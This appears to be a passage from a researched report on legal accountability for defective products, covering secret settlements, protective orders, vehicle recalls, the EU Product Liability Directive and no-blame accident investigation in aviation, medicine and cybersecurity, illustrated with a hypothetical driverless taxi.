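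Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not seem to have ruled since.

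The public might have learned much less if Tesla had settled. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) says the company turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

Tesla has settled other cases. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, describes a confidential settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. The crash killed the driver and seriously injured his brother. The judge had already ruled that claims that Tesla misled customers about Autopilot could proceed, and the settlement avoided a jury trial. According to the report, Tesla usually settles fatal cases like this shortly before trial, and Benavides was the exception.

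### Selling silence

Confidential settlements are common because both sides can gain from them. Suppose publishing the taxi's log would lead 20 other injured cyclists to sue for $1 million each, and half of them would win. Releasing the log would cost the company $10 million, on top of the $1 million it owes the first cyclist. The company would therefore gain by paying her any amount below $11 million to settle and keep quiet. She gains from any offer above $1 million, and so does her lawyer, who gets a third of it. The settlement leaves the other 20 cyclists worse off, but they have no part in the negotiation.

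Burch and Lahav call the extra money a defendant pays for confidentiality a "secrecy premium". They call information from lawsuits a "common good" in two senses, because it is useful to everyone and the plaintiff can sell it. A contingency fee gives the plaintiff's lawyer a reason to find the fault. Because the fee is a share of whatever the defendant pays, including the premium, the lawyer then has a reason to help conceal the fault.

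Some plaintiffs refuse to settle unless they can make the company's documents public. Nine families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 settled with the gunmaker Remington in 2022 for $73 million and the release of thousands of pages of company documents. Their lawyer said they could have settled sooner and more easily if they hadn't insisted on the documents. Relying on every injured person to make that choice would be unwise, especially when someone needs money for surgery.

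### Protective orders

Secrecy often begins well before a settlement. By default, someone who obtains documents through discovery in US federal court may share them with anyone. A judge can forbid this with a protective order, but only for "good cause", such as protecting a trade secret or someone's privacy.

Engstrom and colleagues examined the records of more than 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014 to find out how carefully judges apply this test. About 45 percent of requests for the order came from both sides jointly, and judges granted 95 to 97 percent of these each year. More than half of the judges who considered at least 25 joint requests never refused one.

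The researchers also read 300 of the orders that judges had granted. Of these, 68 percent contained no mention of good cause, and 83 percent contained no specific assessment of why the parties needed secrecy. Appeals courts disagree about whether this is proper. Two accept the parties' agreement in place of good cause until someone challenges the secrecy, while three require the judge to decide independently whether good cause exists.

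Plaintiffs' lawyers agree to protective orders mainly to save time. A company hands over documents faster when it knows they will stay private, and may fight over each one if it fears publicity. Defenders of the orders can therefore argue that secrecy helps the cyclist's lawyer find the tracking fault. That seems right, but other cyclists benefit only if someone can tell them or the regulator about the fault.

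These figures show how easily parties obtain secrecy, but not how often it hides a danger, since many of the orders must have covered ordinary business disputes. Reuters came closer to measuring the harm when it examined the 115 biggest product liability cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years. In 55 of them, lawyers filed information relevant to public health and safety under seal, where the public could not see it. The plaintiffs' own lawyers did this in nearly all of the 55, according to Claims Journal (2019).

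An obvious compromise is to let the parties keep documents from the public but not from the regulator. In 2016, NHTSA recommended that every protective order and settlement include a clause allowing disclosure to the agency, but the recommendation is not binding. Congress has considered bills on the subject since 1989 and has repeatedly failed to pass them.

Some states have gone further. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Identifies Best Practices Regarding Confidentiality Provisions in Settlement Agreements* notes that Florida forbids courts from issuing protective orders that conceal a public hazard. In Texas, court records about probable dangers to public health or safety are presumed to be open to the public.

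Opponents of stricter rules argue that courts exist to settle private disputes, not to inform the public, and worry about the privacy of people who did not choose to be in court. These are reasons to protect a patient's medical records or a company's source code, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that a car's software loses track of cyclists. A judge can usually protect the records and code without hiding the defect.

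### Cases that never reach a courtroom

Some injured people can't sue because they have agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. Companies often put an arbitration clause in the terms that customers accept when they sign up. Arbitration usually involves less discovery than a lawsuit, and the hearing is normally closed to the public. A passenger injured in the driverless taxi may have accepted such a clause when she installed the app. The cyclist never agreed to those terms, so she can still sue.

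Even those who sue rarely get a trial. In the year to September 2019, federal courts closed 311,520 civil cases and held trials in 2,228 of them, or 0.7 percent. The true rate was probably lower, because the official count includes some contested hearings that most people would not call trials. Burch and Lahav think judges should scrutinise secrecy more closely now that trials are rare, since trials once made much of the evidence public without special effort by the judge.

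Many cases end without a trial because the claim was weak, and documents filed with a court are often public even if there is no trial, so the trial rate doesn't measure how much information stays hidden. But defendants can choose which cases to settle, and they have the most reason to settle those with the most damaging evidence.

### The European Union's new rules on evidence

Most European countries have never had discovery on the American scale, so an injured person there may have to prove a defect without seeing the manufacturer's files. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is supposed to help. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly covers software, including AI. It also covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, so a taxi company that builds its own cars cannot avoid liability on the grounds that it never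 sold them.

Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The request has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Her claim also becomes easier to prove, because the court has to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

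- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the case is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

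Losing the log would no longer be a good way for the taxi company to avoid liability. If a court orders the company to produce the log and it doesn't, the court presumes that the car was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise without its best evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good records even if they expect some to be embarrassing. Careful engineers may still create evidence for future plaintiffs, but having no evidence also becomes risky.

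EU countries have to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so cars already on the road by then stay under the old law.

The first country adopted its law around the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by June only about a third of the 27 had even published draft bills. Some countries will probably miss the deadline. An injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

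The directive is also designed mainly to help claimants, not to inform the public. It requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but most cases will presumably settle before reaching those courts. A cyclist in Berlin could use the new rules to find out why the taxi hit her, then accept a confidential settlement that keeps other cyclists in the city from learning about the fault.

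## How defects become recalls

Even if the cyclist accepts a secret settlement, the taxi company may still have to repair the fault in all its cars. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it and recall the product. A recall is a formal notice that a product is defective, and it obliges the manufacturer to repair, replace or refund it. NHTSA oversees recalls of vehicles and their parts. It handled 1,073 in 2024, covering more than 35 million items, according to its report *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

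### From complaint to repair

Drivers can complain to the manufacturer, NHTSA or both. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, the agency's experts review every report, and no set number of reports triggers an investigation. If a pattern worries them, they open a preliminary evaluation and then perhaps an engineering analysis, and they can demand the manufacturer's records. The manufacturer may also notice the pattern first in its own files, and manufacturers decide to start many recalls themselves. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can make a final decision that the defect exists.

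NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* gives a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after someone determines that it affects safety. In a 1987 case about General Motors cars, a federal court held that a manufacturer can't avoid this duty by never making that determination, because the duty also applies when the company should have recognised the defect. But NHTSA has to learn of the problem before it can enforce the duty.

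The manufacturer must then write to every registered owner within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, even if it has no repair ready. It also files quarterly reports on how many vehicles it has repaired. Nearly every step in this process requires a manufacturer.

| Step | Who has to act | What is lost without a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting complaints and claims | The manufacturer, which must keep the records | NHTSA knows only what people tell it directly |
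| Recognising the defect | The manufacturer or NHTSA | NHTSA has to find the cause without the designers' help |
| Reporting it | The manufacturer | Nobody has a duty to describe the defect |
| Telling owners | The manufacturer | Nobody pays to find and write to them |
| Repairing it | The manufacturer, at no charge | Owners pay for the repair or live with the danger |

A carmaker is responsible for defects in the parts it buys as well as those it makes, so someone is still responsible if a supplier fails. Takata, whose airbag inflators could explode and spray metal into the car, went bankrupt in 2017, but the carmakers still had to replace the inflators. If the carmaker itself runs out of money, its legal duty may remain with nobody to pay for the repairs.

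Spare parts are harder to recall because states don't register who owns them. NHTSA says the manufacturer must notify its distributors and the buyers it knows about. If an anonymous online seller closes his account, nobody is left to send the notices, and there may be no list of buyers. Software can also be abandoned. If the taxi company closed and sold its cars, the new owners might not have the source code or the digital key needed to install a repair. NHTSA could warn them about the tracking fault but could not easily fix it.

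The rules address one version of the problem of many hands. A manufacturer once asked NHTSA what happens if the maker of a concrete mixer tells the maker of the truck underneath about a defect, and the truck maker promises to report it but doesn't. The agency answered that both companies would be in violation until one of them filed the report.

### Firestone and Ford

In the 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tyres peeled off at speed, and Ford Explorers fitted with them sometimes rolled over. By February 2000, Firestone had recorded 193 injury claims and 2,288 property damage claims, and faced 66 lawsuits. NHTSA had received about 46 complaints in ten years, or roughly one for every million tyres. The agency did not know about Firestone's figures, because Firestone had to provide them only if asked.

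In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, found 20 cases of tread failure and emailed NHTSA about them. According to Auburn University, the agency thanked him but did not act on the information until early 2000.

McCallum (2002) says in *Rearranging Deck Chairs on the Titanic* that several lawyers suing the companies had recognised a widespread defect as early as 1996. They did not tell NHTSA because an official finding of "no defect" could have ruined their clients' cases. Secrecy orders also helped keep the defect hidden. CBS News interviewed a mother who had settled with both companies over her son's death in 1997 and didn't know what was in the documents they had sealed.

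Strategic Safety, a consultancy that worked on the tyre problem, disputed that unreported lawsuits had misled the regulator. In The Auto Channel's *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article* (2001), it said that NHTSA's complaint database had not been "virtually empty". The database did hold 46 complaints, but they were easy to overlook because they concerned 47 million tyres.

Ford had meanwhile offered to replace the tyres on Explorers in the Persian Gulf region, Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. It did not tell NHTSA about these offers, and it was not required to report repairs abroad.

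A Texas lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old girl helped bring the claims together. In November 1999, the judge ordered Firestone to hand over other complaints and lawsuits about the tyres, according to EBSCO's *Bridgestone/Firestone Announces Massive Recall*. A Houston television station reported on the failures in February 2000, and NHTSA received 44 more complaints before it opened a formal investigation on 2 May. On 9 August, Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

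*Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001) reports that Ford said it had not known the tyres were defective until July 2000, when it received Firestone's confidential claims data. The data showed that an unusually large share of the claims involved one tyre size and tyres from one plant, in Decatur, Illinois. Senator John McCain found it hard to believe that neither company had known of the defect earlier. McCallum notes that by October 2001 the count had reached 271 deaths and more than 700 injuries.

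More data might not have been enough, because NHTSA did not always act on what it had. *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, describes 153 complaints over nine years about fires, smoke or melting in the steering columns of two car models. Staff who analysed the complaints recommended an investigation, but NHTSA never opened one.

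### The TREAD Act

Congress responded within three months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. It requires manufacturers to routinely report claims about deaths and serious injuries, so NHTSA no longer has to know what to ask for. They must also report foreign recalls of vehicles like those they sell in the United States. The act also raised the maximum penalty for a series of related violations from $925,000 to $15 million.

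*Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2001) explained NHTSA's plans, and the agency issued the final rule in 2002. Larger vehicle manufacturers must report each claim of death or injury, and the numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and technical reports from the field. Smaller ones mainly have to report deaths.

In one of NHTSA's examples, the agency opened an investigation in 1996 after receiving four complaints about a release button that broke on some infant car seats. The manufacturer turned out to have received 328 complaints.

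Some manufacturers wanted to report a claim only after confirming that the part in question was involved. NHTSA refused, because lawsuits take years and the vast majority settle without any finding. A lawsuit therefore counts as a claim even if it doesn't mention a defect. If a privately owned car with the same tracking fault injured a cyclist, its manufacturer could pay her a settlement to keep the details secret, but it would still have to report that she had made a claim.

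But the report would not explain why the car hit her. NHTSA decided not to require manufacturers to report their internal investigations, after they argued that a requirement would discourage them from investigating. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about AI developers. NHTSA may therefore get the number of injuries but not the engineers' explanation, as happened with the GM ignition switch.

Documents from lawsuits still mattered after the TREAD Act. Fortune's *Faulty Goodyear Tires May Have Caused Scores of Deaths and Injuries* (2018) describes an investigation of motor home tyres that Goodyear stopped making in 2003. NHTSA opened the investigation only after an Arizona judge released test and customer data that court orders and settlements had kept secret.

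The Act also does not require reports from some of the people who first noticed the Firestone pattern. The Inspector General observed that it does not cover insurers or plaintiffs' lawyers. McCallum would extend the reporting duty to those lawyers. That would have helped in 1996, but it would sometimes force a lawyer to risk her client's case for the benefit of strangers. Requiring the manufacturer to report the same lawsuit avoids this conflict, if the manufacturer complies.

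### Three lawsuits over one product

A similar rule covers household and recreational products. Congress added section 37 to the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1990 because it worried that companies were reporting too few hazards, according to National Law Review (2021). A manufacturer or importer must report a product model to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if three lawsuits alleging death or grievous injury end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period.

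Suppose a robot lawnmower fails to detect bare feet and three children lose toes in separate accidents. Their parents sue, and the manufacturer settles all three cases in the same year. It then has 30 days to report them to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, even if it still denies that the mower was at fault. The Commission's *Reports Submitted Pursuant to Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (1992) calls this rule a "safety net" for hazards that companies have failed to report, whether deliberately or by mistake. Companies already have a broader duty to report unreasonable risks, but that duty requires them to judge the risk, while section 37 only requires them to count lawsuits.

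The law makes reporting less risky for manufacturers. They do not have to say how much they paid, the Commission must keep most of the information confidential, and the report is not an admission of liability. These protections probably make companies more willing to comply, but they also mean that the report itself does not warn other parents.

The way lawsuits are counted can also delay or prevent a report. The two-year periods are fixed, and the current one ends on 31 December 2026. If the lawnmower company settled two cases in December 2026 and two more in January 2027, it would not have to report any of them unless it lost or settled another case in one of the two periods. Several lawsuits over a single accident count as one. A lawsuit doesn't count until it is over, so children could keep losing toes for years while the first lawsuits were pending. Manufacturers covered by the TREAD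 Act have to report a claim much sooner.

Even when the Commission learns of a hazard, it generally has to hold a hearing before ordering a recall (Congressional Research Service, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*). Congress seems to have been unsure how much section 37 would help, since it told the Commission to report on whether the information had been useful (U.S. Code, 1990).

### Does liability speed up recalls?

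There is little evidence on whether liability makes companies recall products sooner. Recall dates are public, but the date a company first knew about a defect usually comes out only in a lawsuit or an inquiry, so the best-documented delays are probably among the worst.

Counting who starts recalls doesn't show what prompted them. Firestone's recall was officially voluntary, but NHTSA had suggested it five days earlier, and lawsuits and television reports had already put pressure on the company. When NHTSA later asked Firestone to recall other tyres as well, it refused, so the agency warned the owners of those tyres itself.

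Insurance can give a company a reason to delay a recall because, as Rothberg and colleagues note, most standard liability policies don't cover the direct costs of a recall, such as replacement parts. Suppose an insurer pays 90 percent of the taxi company's injury claims but none of its repair costs. The ten injuries caused by the tracking fault would then cost the company $1 million, while preventing them would still cost $8 million. Unless its premiums rise enough to make up the difference, the company saves money by waiting.

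A recall can also help people who sue. If the company recalls its software in June, a cyclist injured in March might tell the jury that the company effectively admitted the defect. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars her from using a later repair to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. She may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the company denies it.

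The protection doesn't apply to a cyclist injured in July, after the recall, and courts often admit the company's own analysis of what went wrong. They disagree about whether the rule covers repairs that a regulator demanded, since it exists to encourage voluntary ones.

Some states offer less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and face many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence. This is plausible if the company expects most victims to sue, but less so if it expects few claims.

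Rule 407 also doesn't protect a company from the publicity of a recall. Injured people and their lawyers may learn from it that a defect may have caused their accident. Customers filed class actions against Firestone after its recall, and its parent company's share price fell by about half. For a company deciding whether to announce a defect, these consequences may well matter more than what a jury is allowed to hear. It is therefore uncertain whether liability speeds up recalls on balance, and this probably depends on how likely the company thinks someone else is to discover the defect.

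### Recalled cars that nobody repairs

The data on what happens after a recall are much better. On average, manufacturers repaired 65.8 percent of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, according to NHTSA. The rate is around 87 percent for vehicles up to three years old and falls as they age. If a million cars were recalled for the tracking fault and the average held, about 342,000 would still have it.

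Many owners never receive recall notices because cars are resold and people move. One manufacturer found that around 45 percent of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices. Other owners do not understand the danger. In interviews about the Takata recalls, many thought the airbag might fail to inflate, when it could explode. About 40 percent of those surveyed gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair.

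Manufacturers can get more recalled vehicles repaired when they try harder or have help. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as those from manufacturers' notices alone, and emails from a toll road operator in Virginia produced even higher rates. These were mostly trials within the Takata recalls, which had unusual publicity and were backed by a consent order (a court-like settlement), so the same methods might raise repair rates less in an ordinary recall.

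NHTSA cannot force owners to have their cars repaired. US law forbids dealers to sell new cars with open recalls but generally allows them to sell used ones. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags and reached a repair rate of 99.9 percent. A duty on the manufacturer can therefore leave a third of the danger in place unless someone also has a duty to bring in the car.

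### Repair by software update

A software update avoids most of these problems. The taxi company owns its whole fleet and can install the repair overnight, without finding owners or asking them to visit a dealer. Privately owned cars can download updates too, although some may be offline or need their owner's consent. Installing the update costs almost nothing per car, so the company has less reason to delay once its engineers have written it.

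The company could be tempted to install the update without telling anyone. NHTSA says that a manufacturer must file a recall for an unreasonable safety risk even if the problem is "governed by software", so the company must report the defect even if it is easy to repair. But an update is easier to hide than a mechanical recall, because it can go out among dozens of routine changes, while a mechanical recall requires the company to order parts and instruct dealers. Cyclists near the company's cars would be safer, but other companies would not learn to check their software for the same fault, and the woman with the broken hip might never find out why the car hit her.

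Updates can also destroy evidence. To find out why the taxi lost track of her, an expert needs the software version that was running at the time, and the company may have replaced it on every car within hours. Unless the company keeps a copy of that version along with the sensor log, nobody will be able to replay the crash.

Finally, a completion rate of 100 percent shows only that every car has the new software. In a mechanical recall, a bad repair reaches cars gradually, and dealers may notice the problem before they have worked on every car, but a bad software update can give the whole fleet a new fault at once. NHTSA can find out whether the update worked only if somebody keeps counting the cyclists the cars hit afterwards.

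## Investigating without blame

An engineer at the taxi company may have noticed the lost tracks months before the cyclist broke her hip. If the engineer wrote the faulty code and expects to lose her job over it, she has good reason to keep quiet. Suppose ten engineers each see the software lose a cyclist once. If all ten report it, the company has a pattern to investigate, but if nine are afraid to, it has a single report that somebody will probably blame on a dirty sensor.

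Many safety researchers therefore think that blame makes accidents more likely. This challenges accountability more seriously than the philosophers' worries about unfairness do, because it implies that accountability destroys the information it is supposed to produce. People in aviation have acted on this idea for decades.

### Accident inquiries in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) says that the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Investigators must be independent of the aviation authorities, and their work must be separate from any court case. Since 26 November 2026, the rules have also covered some remotely piloted aircraft.

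The annex restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witnesses' statements to investigators and draft reports. A country may release them for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The restriction reflects a worry that people will stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used outside the investigation.

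In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and some road and rail crashes. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the Board's report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case against a helicopter company in which the judge struck both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

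This protection covers the Board's conclusions but generally not the facts its investigators record. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the barred report as the one containing the Board's conclusions, and defines the investigators' factual report separately. If the NTSB investigated the taxi crash, the cyclist's lawyer could not show the jury the Board's opinion that the tracking fault caused it. But he could generally use the investigators' record of what the software had registered, and pay an expert to draw the same conclusion.

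Cooperation is mandatory even when an investigation does not assign blame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB investigators can subpoena evidence, enter the crash site, copy records and question anyone with relevant knowledge. An airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its internal memos about the accident until the Board releases them.

The NTSB also gets help from the companies involved. Under NTSB guidance (2024), the operator, the manufacturers and the unions usually take part in gathering facts, while the Board alone analyses them and determines the cause. The NTSB excludes lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers. A company that withholds information can lose its place in the investigation. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the Board its findings. NHTSA requires less than this from carmakers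 in their routine defect reports.

This arrangement lets a manufacturer's engineers help examine their own product, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But they know the product best, and the Board would struggle to replace them.

### Two million confessions

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control and hit a mountain on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

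In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and may phone her with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with her name on it as proof that she filed, removes identifying details from the rest and destroys the original. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

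In return, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence for the mistake, although it may still record a violation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions:

- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The case does not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years.
- She filed the report within ten days.

The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports, and NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting to land,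 and arranged a correction. About a quarter of the alerts between 2014 and 2023 concerned the state of airport facilities, so reporters were often warning about hazards they had not created.

The effect on accidents is harder to establish. AOPA says only about 7 percent of reports reach the public online database, and NASA's analysts choose which ones. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid dataset. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have become more common, or pilots may have become more willing to report it.

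Flying has become much safer over the past few decades. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that people attribute much of this improvement to shared incident databases. But after the 1974 crash the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, training and radar improved. Individual alerts are better evidence than the overall trend because we can see what someone reported and what someone else then fixed.

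### Just culture

The conditions on the FAA's promise reflect the idea of just culture, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He thought employers should not punish every error, but should not excuse everything either, because workers lose respect for an employer who tolerates obvious recklessness. People should trust that they can report honest mistakes, and should know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

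Reason proposed a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Was she drunk or on drugs? Did she knowingly break a rule that she could reasonably have followed? If the answers are all no, the next question is whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in her position. If so, punishing her achieves little, because her replacement would probably make the same mistake.

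An engineer who missed a fault that most engineers would have missed needs better tests, not a reprimand. One who deleted a failing test to meet a deadline may deserve punishment. If the whole team deletes failing tests because a manager told them to, investigators should ask the manager about it.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, is sceptical of the line between error and recklessness. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that recklessness is a judgement someone makes afterwards, with the benefit of hindsight, rather than a fact about the accident, so it matters a great deal who makes it. A manager judging her own staff may prefer to conclude that one engineer was reckless rather than that the deadline was impossible. In later work, Dekker suggests asking instead who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need.

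Dekker is right that the manager has a conflict of interest, but that is mainly a reason to let someone more independent decide. If nobody ever calls anything reckless, the engineer who deletes tests has no reason to stop. Even Dekker assumes in his questions that somebody has an obligation to the person who was hurt.

### Hospitals that admit mistakes

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to change how they handled malpractice. When a patient is injured, the hospital investigates and tells her what it finds. If the care was unreasonable, it apologises and offers compensation. If it thinks the care was reasonable, it explains why and defends itself in court if necessary.

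*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the program began.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

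The hospitals' liability costs also fell by about 59 percent. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. The study also counted claims, not injuries. Patients may have sued less because fewer were hurt, or because an apology and a quick payment satisfied them.

Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) used a stronger design in *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*. They compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some of the four, most other outcomes showed no significant change, and none of the four did worse.

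These results are good evidence that honesty doesn't cause a surge in lawsuits, but they don't show that patients became safer. The programmes also keep the hospital accountable. It has to investigate, explain itself and pay, and a patient who thinks the offer is too low can still sue. An individual doctor may face less blame because the hospital answers for her.

Lawsuits can also contribute to learning in medicine. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists study insurers' files on finished malpractice cases, and they have used the pooled data to develop recommended practices. Trout and colleagues credit these practices with helping to sharply reduce deaths. Other hospitals could benefit only because someone sued, which created the files, and someone then shared them.

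### New Zealand's no-fault scheme

New Zealand went further than Michigan. Since 1974, a state fund has compensated people injured in accidents, and they generally can't sue for compensation. They can still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct, but such cases are rare.

Injured patients at first had to show either a medical error or a rare and severe complication. Proving an error meant proving fault, which gave doctors a reason not to help their patients claim. Parliament removed the requirement in 2005. A patient now has to show that treatment caused her injury and that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment.

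The Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the scheme, therefore learns about many injuries that a malpractice insurer would never see because nobody was negligent. Its files record the treatment, the injury and the medical evidence connecting them. If it believes the public is at risk, it must tell the authority responsible for patient safety.

But the Corporation learns only of injuries that lead to a claim. Near misses don't lead to claims, and many injured patients don't know they could make one. The Corporation also doesn't need to establish whether better care would have prevented the injury, so its files may not include what another hospital most needs to know. The patient also has no lawyer going through the hospital's emails.

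A separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, investigates complaints about poor care and can refer a doctor for disciplinary proceedings. Few patients complain. Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand*, found that 0.4 percent of the injuries reviewers had identified in hospital records led to a complaint, as did 4 percent of the serious, preventable ones. These estimates rest on a handful of complaints, but they suggest that patients in New Zealand call their doctors to account about as rarely as patients in the United States.

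New Zealand's hospitals do not seem unusually safe or dangerous. A review of records from 1998 found that 12.9 percent of admissions involved an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by health care. Similar reviews in places where patients could sue found 10.8 percent in two London hospitals and 16.6 percent in Australia. The reviews' methods differed too much to rank the three countries, but removing lawsuits does not appear to have made care much safer or much more dangerous.

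### Lawyers and cyberattacks

After a cyberattack, the whole company may fear blame, not just individual employees, because customers whose data leaked may sue it. The company usually hires a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. Communications made to obtain legal advice are privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit generally cannot demand them, and the lawyer hopes the privilege will also cover the technical findings.

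Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit who at the company may see the findings, and sometimes ask for no written report. The lawyers may also refuse to share the findings with the company's insurer. As a result, other companies don't learn how the attackers got in, and even the company that paid for the investigation may not learn how to prevent another attack.

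This is probably the best evidence that accountability can suppress information, because the lawyers hide the findings on account of liability. The interviews can't measure how much security improves when investigators write freely, and a company with no legal exposure might still hide an embarrassing report from its customers. But the taxi company's lawyers would have the same incentive, and could tell the engineers to explain the tracking fault by telephone and write nothing down.

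Aviation has reduced the same problem without abolishing lawsuits, because an airline that fears being sued still has to give the NTSB its records. By contrast, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to study major attacks, could not subpoena anyone. The government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Who still has to answer

The no-blame systems differ in whom they protect, but each leaves somebody accountable.

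| System | What it protects people from | Who still has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | A finding of fault, and use of the Board's conclusions in lawsuits over damages | The airline and manufacturer, which must supply evidence and can still be sued |
| NASA's reporting system | Fines and licence suspensions for honest mistakes | Airlines, airports and the FAA, which receive the alerts |
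| Michigan's disclosure programme | Much of the hostility and delay of a lawsuit | The hospital, which investigates and pays |
| New Zealand's scheme | Nearly all lawsuits over injuries | The state fund for the money, and doctors and hospitals for the quality of care |

NASA's system comes closest to working without an accountable organisation, since a pilot can file a report whatever her airline thinks. But the *ASRS Program Briefing* says the system has no direct authority to correct safety problems and relies on others to do it. If nobody had been responsible for the taxiway in Los Angeles, there would have been nobody to alert about the painted X.

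In France, no-blame inquiries coexist even with criminal prosecution. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that in May an appeals court overturned the acquittal of Air France and Airbus over the loss of Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Newsday (2026) adds that both companies said they would appeal. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that in September a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of manslaughter over the crash of an aircraft it had chartered to Air Algérie.

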